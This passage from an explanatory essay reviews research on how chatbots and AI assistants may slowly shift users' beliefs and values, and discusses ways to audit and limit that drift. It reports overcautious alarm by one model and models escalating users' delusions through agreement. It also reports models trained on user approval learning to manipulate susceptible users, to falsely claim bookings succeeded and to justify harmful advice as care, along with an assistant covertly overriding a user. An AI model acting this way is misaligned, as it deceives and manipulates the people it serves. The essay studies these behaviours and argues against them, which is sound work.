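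The experiment also does not show what a mistaken warning would do, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. If a tag can make people discount bad advice, it can presumably make them discount good advice too, such as a recommendation to see a doctor. Smith and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that an interface could become a "protective honeypot" if its warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system.

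### What one sitting leaves out

PUPPET, the DeepMind studies and the DISARM experiment each took a single sitting and measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so they cannot show whether a change lasted until the next day or what a second conversation would have added. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. However, that experiment tried to correct false beliefs, and the effects of hidden steering might fade faster or more slowly.

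The total effect of many conversations depends heavily on how quickly the changes fade. Suppose each conversation moves someone's belief by 2 points. If half of the accumulated change wears off before the next conversation, the total never exceeds 4 points. If only a tenth wears off, the total approaches 20. If none does, it reaches 60 points after thirty conversations, which equals the drop in the woman's trust in her family over thirty months. An experiment done in one sitting can estimate only the first 2 points.

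A 2-point shift from one conversation would be difficult to detect. In PUPPET, the changes between the first and second ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a trial would need roughly 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. If the changes lasted and added up, ten conversations per person would produce a 20-point difference, and about 20 people in each group would be enough to detect it, assuming the variation stayed the same. A small trial over several weeks could therefore reveal a slow effect that a much larger trial of single conversations might miss.

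Steering people towards a harmful belief for weeks would be hard to justify, even if researchers explained everything at the end. They could learn much of what they need by having the chatbot encourage something beneficial instead, such as regular exercise. Participants would agree in advance to talk to a chatbot that might try to influence them, without being told the subject. The results would show how fast changes accumulate and fade, though people who have been warned may resist more than ordinary users.

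### Drift without a manipulator

People's beliefs can also move a long way when nobody has given the chatbot a hidden aim. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar ones.

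The study covers three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion, where the chatbot could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion, where someone leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether her boyfriend is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where someone hands over decisions that ought to reflect his own values, for example by sending his girlfriend messages that the chatbot has written word for word.

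The ratings describe the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe, because a transcript seldom shows what people really value or what they did next. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

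Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Several regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

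At rates this low, even a small share of mistaken ratings matters. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. If the AI had wrongly rated one conversation in 3,000 as severe for reality distortion, those errors would account for 500 of the roughly 1,140 cases it found.

Claude seldom made things up in these conversations. Reality distortion more often grew through agreement. A user would voice a suspicion, Claude would confirm it emphatically, and the user would come back with a larger one. Most groups of conversations with this kind of distortion escalated as they went on. The distortion grew in small steps, but it does not fit the usual idea of a manipulator leading a victim, because the user chose the direction. Claude did not offer the resistance that a sceptical friend might have.

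About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Distortion was more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority. The study does not show that Claude isolated anyone, since lonely people may use chatbots more. It also does not show how much of the distortion Claude caused, because some users might have reached the same beliefs alone or in an online forum.

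The method could not follow one person across conversations. If someone came to believe in a conspiracy during a single conversation of 100 exchanges, the change could show up in the results, but if it took thirty short conversations, each might look harmless. For the same reason, the rates do not show how many people were affected. The 1,140 severe cases might involve 1,140 people, or 114 people with ten such conversations each.

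To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models do not fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or better models may have given them fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, which would make distorted conversations a larger share of those rated.

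Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It fell below average when they had made judgements or acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect these harms would therefore learn about the messages people regretted sending but miss the false beliefs they still held. Training a chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse.

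### Thirty days with a simulated user

It is easier to follow a chatbot over time than a person. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, wrote 30 messages from an imaginary man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and sent them to 15 AI models, one a day. On the first day he asks whether companies or governments might be tracking his data. On day 5 his online recommendations feel very personal, and by day 10 he asks whether somebody is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts. On day 13 he wonders whether his family is under the same influence. Each message goes only a little further than the last, but by the thirtieth he is losing touch with reality.

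Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as ordinary questions or as possible signs of mental illness. Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories, which cover 13 of the 15 models.

| Trajectory | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Premature alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Treated the messages as signs of illness from day 3 and at once advised him to stop using the chatbot |
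| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Recognised possible illness on days 7 and 14, but never advised him to step away from the chatbot |
| Late and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | First recognised possible illness between days 21 and 26 |
| Joining in the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never came to treat the messages as signs of illness |

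The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, recognised the problem by day 6 and held to that view from about day 10. On most days, they also advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, never recognised the problem, so these results can go out of date within one release. Sterna and colleagues collected the replies in November and December 2025.

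The four models that never recognised the illness still changed their replies as the days passed and the man got worse, giving fewer factual explanations and more psychological interpretation. All 30 messages were in one conversation, so the lack of a record can't have been the problem. These models adjusted to the man's latest state, much as a moving baseline does, and did not treat how far he had changed since his first message as a warning.

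Sterna and colleagues also measured how much closer in meaning each reply was to that day's message than to his messages from other days. The models that joined in the delusion scored highest and the Claude 4.5 models lowest. A company could calculate this for real conversations with little compute, but a detailed rebuttal of a delusion discusses the same subjects as the delusion and might score just as high.

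The man's messages were scripted, so his message on day 20 was the same whether the chatbot had challenged or encouraged him on day 19. The study therefore shows how models respond to a decline, but not whether they cause one. Each model also went through the script only once.

The study also had no second script in which a tired man's worries about privacy stay ordinary, so we can't tell how often Claude Haiku 4.5 would have alarmed a healthy person. Sterna and colleagues call the model's response premature because it left little room for reassurance or for testing his suspicions against the facts. Someone whose brother had become psychotic might well prefer that response to one from a model that took three weeks to show concern.

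### Auditing changes in belief

Shen and colleagues argue that safety work should move from detecting manipulative tactics to "belief impact" auditing, which would measure how conversations change people's beliefs. A long trial would be the most direct way to do this. A company could ask consenting users about a range of beliefs, randomly give them different versions of a chatbot, and ask again after several weeks. The first answers would serve as a fixed baseline, and the difference between the groups would estimate how much the chatbot had shifted beliefs, without anyone having to decide whether a particular reply was manipulative.

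An audit's results would depend on which beliefs and users it covered. In the DeepMind studies, the chatbot was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An audit of political opinions in one country could therefore miss a large effect on financial decisions in another.

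Trials of this kind would also miss harm that is severe but rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 moved by 60 points and nobody else moved. The average would change by only 0.06 points, and a trial would need about two million people in each group to detect it reliably. Finding those users would take a search for warning signs like the one Sharma and colleagues carried out, but across each person's conversations. The company would then have to keep a long record of what each user believes, which would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate that user.

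The company would also need software that can track changing beliefs. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested seven older models on 2,400 invented histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations. The models had to estimate what the imaginary user currently believed. Ideally, an estimate would change when the user met new evidence and otherwise stay the same. When the models had access to earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of changing its estimate was 63 percentage points higher with new evidence than without new evidence, and GPT-4o's was 42 points higher.

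BeliefShift also can't show that chatbots push users towards new beliefs, because no real users took part and the researchers fixed the histories in advance. Myakala and colleagues write as if it did, but any drift it measures is in a model's estimate of an imaginary person's beliefs. The main drift score is also flawed, because its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's belief. When the user's belief stays the same, the model therefore gets a perfect score however far its estimate moves.

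Auditors would still need transcripts, because a measured change in belief, like the woman's falling ratings, does not show whether the influence behind it was legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues also count a failed attempt at manipulation as a harm in itself, because it is meant to bypass a person's reasoning. But transcripts may not be enough. In their policy studies, the chatbot that was not told to manipulate had a hidden goal throughout, yet more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the cues they were looking for. An auditor would have found that goal in the chatbot's instructions.

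## How an AI that learns a person's values could judge a slow change

When a person's wishes have changed, someone has to decide which of them a value-learning AI should serve. Suppose the woman whose trust in her family fell by 2 points a month had an AI assistant throughout. At the start, she rated her trust at 80 and asked the assistant to keep her Sundays free for her sister. Two years later, she rates it at 32 and asks the assistant to decline her sister's invitations. Her partner, her therapist or the assistant itself may have caused the change, or she may have changed her mind on her own.

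Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this kind of problem in 2018, in posts listed on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. Most work on alignment tries to make an AI do what its principal wants, and Dai asked what that achieves if the AI can corrupt those wants. Image classifiers can fail badly on pictures unlike their training data, and Dai suspected that human values are also reliable only in fairly familiar situations. An AI that sincerely searched for what someone would like most might then find something that appeals to her for bad reasons, such as a new addiction or a persuasive but wrong argument.

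Dai also expected people to use their own AIs to deliberately change other people's values. He thought manipulating someone would be easier than defending them, because a manipulator can check whether the target has adopted the intended values, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also hold back the person's own moral development.

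One can fairly object that nobody's values can be wrong by their own standard. If the woman now prefers to spend Sundays without her sister, the assistant should serve that preference too. Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others, and that a value with a deep justification has a better claim than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. If he is right, the history of a preference matters, and an assistant that knows only her present wishes lacks information it needs.

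### A model that follows the person

If an assistant keeps updating its model of a person, its baseline moves as she changes. Suppose that each month its new estimate of her trust is 80 per cent of the old estimate plus 20 per cent of her latest rating. If her rating starts at 80 and falls by 2 points a month, the estimate settles about 8 points above her latest rating and is about 40 after two years. Developers who judge the model by how closely it tracks her would find that it had worked well throughout, even though it no longer shows that she started at 80.

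Freezing the first model would preserve that information, but it risks what Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call "reward lock-in" in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns a man's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the model periodically may not help, because if the AI has kept him in the same frame of mind, he will state the same preferences again.

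An AI that relies on a frozen model of someone's values may still change that person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

These problems arise when the assistant acts on its old model of her values. It could instead act on the current model and keep the old one for comparison. She would still be free to grow, and a wide gap between the two models would be a reason to look into the change.

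### How changing someone can raise the score

Carroll and colleagues build on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that takes a series of actions and receives a reward for each. The rule that assigns rewards is usually fixed, but they make it depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same action can earn a different reward depending on which version of the person judges it.

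Suppose a company trains the woman's assistant to maximize the total of her monthly satisfaction ratings, each out of 10, over two months. Each month, the assistant can arrange visits to her family or encourage quiet evenings at home. At first she would rate visits 6, because some fall through, and quiet evenings 4. A month of encouragement would change her taste, so that she rated quiet evenings 10 and visits 3. The assistant gets 6 + 6 = 12 by arranging visits in both months and 4 + 10 = 14 by encouraging quiet evenings in both. It therefore scores higher by changing her taste, even though nobody told it to isolate her.

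The better course depends on which of her preferences count:

| Preferences used to judge both months | Visits in both months | Quiet evenings in both months |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 12 | 14 |
| Those she had at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Those she has at the end | 12 | 20 |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement in effect use people's preferences at each moment. Using her final preferences favours influence even more, because it ignores her low opinion of quiet evenings in the first month. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Using her initial preferences gives the intuitively right answer here, but it amounts to using the frozen model again.

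The assistant gains more from the change when it looks further ahead. Over 24 months, visits would earn 144 points and quiet evenings 234, because quiet evenings earn 2 points fewer than visits in the first month and 4 more in every later one. In Carroll and colleagues' example, influencing a person earns more than leaving him alone only over three or more steps. An AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, losing 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy material and gaining 100 each time after that. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points and influencing him earns 0, but over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and influencing him earns 100.

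They also prove a more general result for a simplified model of a person who has two possible states and can never return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than before it, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the switch.

An assistant that planned only one month ahead would arrange visits, since 6 is more than 4. But a short horizon does not remove influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. Similarly, an assistant may please the woman by agreeing when she complains about her sister, and a hundred such replies could change her view of her sister even if the assistant never plans beyond the next one.

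### Training on users' approval

Training on approval can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. The model learned to encourage harmful habits when users wanted support for them, and to tell users their ticket was booked when the booking tool had failed.

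The model could also learn whom to manipulate. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to prevent these behaviours had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. When Williams and colleagues used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Filtering out harmful replies can therefore favour influence that is harder to see.

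These experiments show what training can reward, but not a slow change in anyone's values. The conversations had one or two steps, and language models played the users. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm.

The problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened an existing signal that had kept flattery in check.

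### Comparing her with a life without the AI

Developers could penalise an AI for any shift it causes in its users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. They trained a model on past choices to infer each user's preferences and predict how these would change under an unreleased recommender. To estimate how preferences would have changed without interference, they simulated a recommender that showed items at random.

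They then trained a recommender to do well by three standards at once: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The table compares it with a recommender trained only on the first standard. Both recommenders planned ahead and learned directly from the simulated users.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
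|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

With real people, a developer would have to rely on the learned model of users both to train a recommender and to evaluate it. When Carroll and colleagues tried this, the penalty still helped. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the manipulative, unpenalised one, giving it a total of 7.17 across the three standards when its true total was 3.36. The researchers had also designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by shifting their preferences, and real people's preferences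 probably change in more complicated ways.

It is unclear what the woman's case should be compared with. A random recommender is a rough substitute for having no recommender, but an assistant that answered her messages at random would not show how she would have lived without an assistant.

A more serious problem arises if her partner is the manipulator. Her rating would then have fallen to 32 even without the assistant, so the assistant's induced shift would be zero. If the assistant had reminded her of her sister's kindness and kept her rating at 60, it would have caused a shift of 28 points and been penalized. To avoid this, the comparison would have to leave out the partner's influence as well, and someone would first have to decide that his influence was illegitimate.

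### Removing the incentive to change her

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid deciding which preferences are desirable. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, and they suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Their method trains an AI so that it gains nothing by influencing the delicate part.

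The method starts from a diagram of causes. In the woman's case, the assistant's action affects her satisfaction both directly and indirectly, by changing her tastes. Training removes the indirect path by scoring each action as if her tastes had developed as they would under some default action. If the default doesn't change her tastes, encouraging quiet evenings earns 4 + 4 = 8 instead of 14. Visits still earn 12, so the assistant no longer gains by changing her tastes.

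An AI with no incentive to change someone can still do so by accident. An assistant that drafts all of a woman's messages might weaken her habit of talking to her sister, even if nothing in its training rewards that. Farquhar and colleagues must therefore also assume that the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that many real settings do not appear to meet this condition, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender as evidence.

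The method also needs a good model of how the woman's tastes respond to what the assistant does. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot isolate the effect along one path. If her partner is changing her, removing the assistant's incentive to do the same does not give it a reason to help her notice.

### Asking the earlier and later selves

Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be "reflectively endorsed". An AI could test for this by considering whether the woman would have endorsed the path two years ago, and whether she endorses it now after seeing all of it.

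She needs to see the whole path because she could approve of every step and still not approve of the end point. The philosopher Warren Quinn made this point in 1990 with the puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may stay where he is or receive $10,000 to move up one setting, but he may never go back. Moving up looks sensible every week, since he gains money and feels no worse. Yet he ends up in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

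Nobody deceives the man, and his dislike of pain need not weaken. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there. Quinn also let him try other settings at the start of each week before returning to his own, so he can compare, say, setting 600 directly with 0. An assistant could give the woman a similar comparison by showing her what she said two years ago beside what she says now.

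Her case is harder because her preferences have changed as well. The man in pain wants to go back, but she may look at the whole path and be content with where it led. Bob would also approve of his path once he had become a conspiracy theorist. The later self's approval is therefore weaker evidence the more the manipulation has succeeded.

Requiring the earlier self's approval guards against this, but it can also block changes she could not have understood in advance. Before therapy, a woman who grew up in a violent home might have defended her parents and rejected anything that would lead her to trust them less. Requiring both selves to approve would then block the therapist's work, while accepting either one's approval could permit the partner's manipulation. Carroll and colleagues consider an even stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if every possible later version of the person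 is at least as well satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. In several of their examples, including Bob's, this rule permits the AI only to do nothing.

The assistant would do better to ask the earlier self about the process than about the result. Before therapy, the woman could not have said whether she wanted to trust her family less, but she could have agreed to talk to someone who explained what they were doing and let her leave when she wanted. She probably would not have agreed to let a partner disparage her sister for two years without telling her why. The assistant could ask her at the start what kinds of influence she would accept, and keep her answers as a fixed baseline.

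The assistant would still need to know what had happened, and it may have no record of some of the influence. How it presents the record could also affect her judgement. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that the wording and order of questions change the preferences people express. A summary that began with her sister's unkindest remark could lead her to approve of a path she would otherwise have questioned. She should therefore be able to read her own earlier words as well as any summary.

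### Asking people outside the influence

People outside the manipulator's influence may notice what the woman and her assistant cannot. Her sister might know that the partner answers her phone, and an old friend might remember that she once looked forward to Sundays. Sources the manipulator does not control limit how far he can move the baseline, as they do for a detector that retrains on recent data.

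These people may also be wrong or have interests of their own. If the woman is in therapy because of her family's violence, her relatives are the most likely to call the therapist a manipulator. An assistant that gave their view much weight would side with the family she is trying to leave. It would do better to ask outsiders for facts, such as when they last saw her and who cancelled the visit, than whether her new values are acceptable.

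Consultation also exposes her private life. She could reduce this risk by choosing two or three people at the start and deciding what the assistant may ask them and when. A manipulator already close to her might get onto the list, so the list should include people who do not depend on one another.

If the assistant is the source of the change, outsiders help only if they are not under the same influence. Friends who use the same assistant may have changed in the same way, and would then find her new views normal. Dai also saw a danger that other people might pass on messages from their AIs without anyone knowing.

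### Asking, slowing down and refusing

A difference of 48 points between her first rating and her latest justifies asking her about the change, but little more. The assistant could show her both ratings and ask what changed her mind. It should do so only when it has reason to think she is alone, since the question could put her in danger if her partner reads her messages.

The assistant should keep her original rating of 80 as the baseline even after she confirms a change. Suppose it instead asks her to confirm the change whenever her rating has moved 20 points, then measures from the new rating. She would confirm at 60 and again at 40, and so approve a fall of 40 points without ever considering it as a whole. The second question should therefore show her the original 80. Once she has considered the whole change, the assistant need not keep asking, because repeated questions could themselves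 pressure her to change back.

An assistant has the most reason to slow down when a request would be hard to reverse. If a user asks it to decline one Sunday lunch with her sister, it can do so immediately, because she can accept the next invitation. If she asks for help giving her partner control of her savings, it could suggest that she wait a week and speak to a lawyer alone. The delay does little harm if she has made up her mind, and it gives her time to think if someone is pressuring her. But small requests can add up to a result that is just as hard to reverse. Declining every lunch for a year may end her relationship with her sister, as one angry letter could, so the assistant should also tell her about the combined effect of the refusals.

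An assistant has a stronger basis for refusing a request if the person asked it in advance to refuse. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant has reason to remind her of what she wanted and perhaps to wait before ordering. But she may have changed her mind, and if she could never withdraw the first instruction, her earlier self would have permanent control over her.

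The same paper shows why no formula based only on ratings can settle such cases. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her ratings follow exactly the same pattern as Bob's, yet many people would accept the nudges for Diana and object to the conspiracy theories for Bob. Carroll and colleagues warn that even the nudges may be paternalistic, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone.

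An assistant that decided it knew better might secretly accept the sister's invitations or hide the partner's messages. This would be manipulation even if it meant to protect the woman, because it would be influencing her while concealing its aim. Its own explanation would not be reliable evidence that it was protecting her. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If the assistant may have caused the change, somebody with no stake in her approval should review what it did.

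If the woman has seen the whole record in private and still wants to decline her sister's invitations, the assistant should decline them. She might give the same answer if she were being manipulated, so this rule will sometimes fail. The assistant can still tell her that it is concerned and make it easy for her to contact her sister later. If it overruled her, it would be controlling whom she sees, even when she had simply changed her mind.
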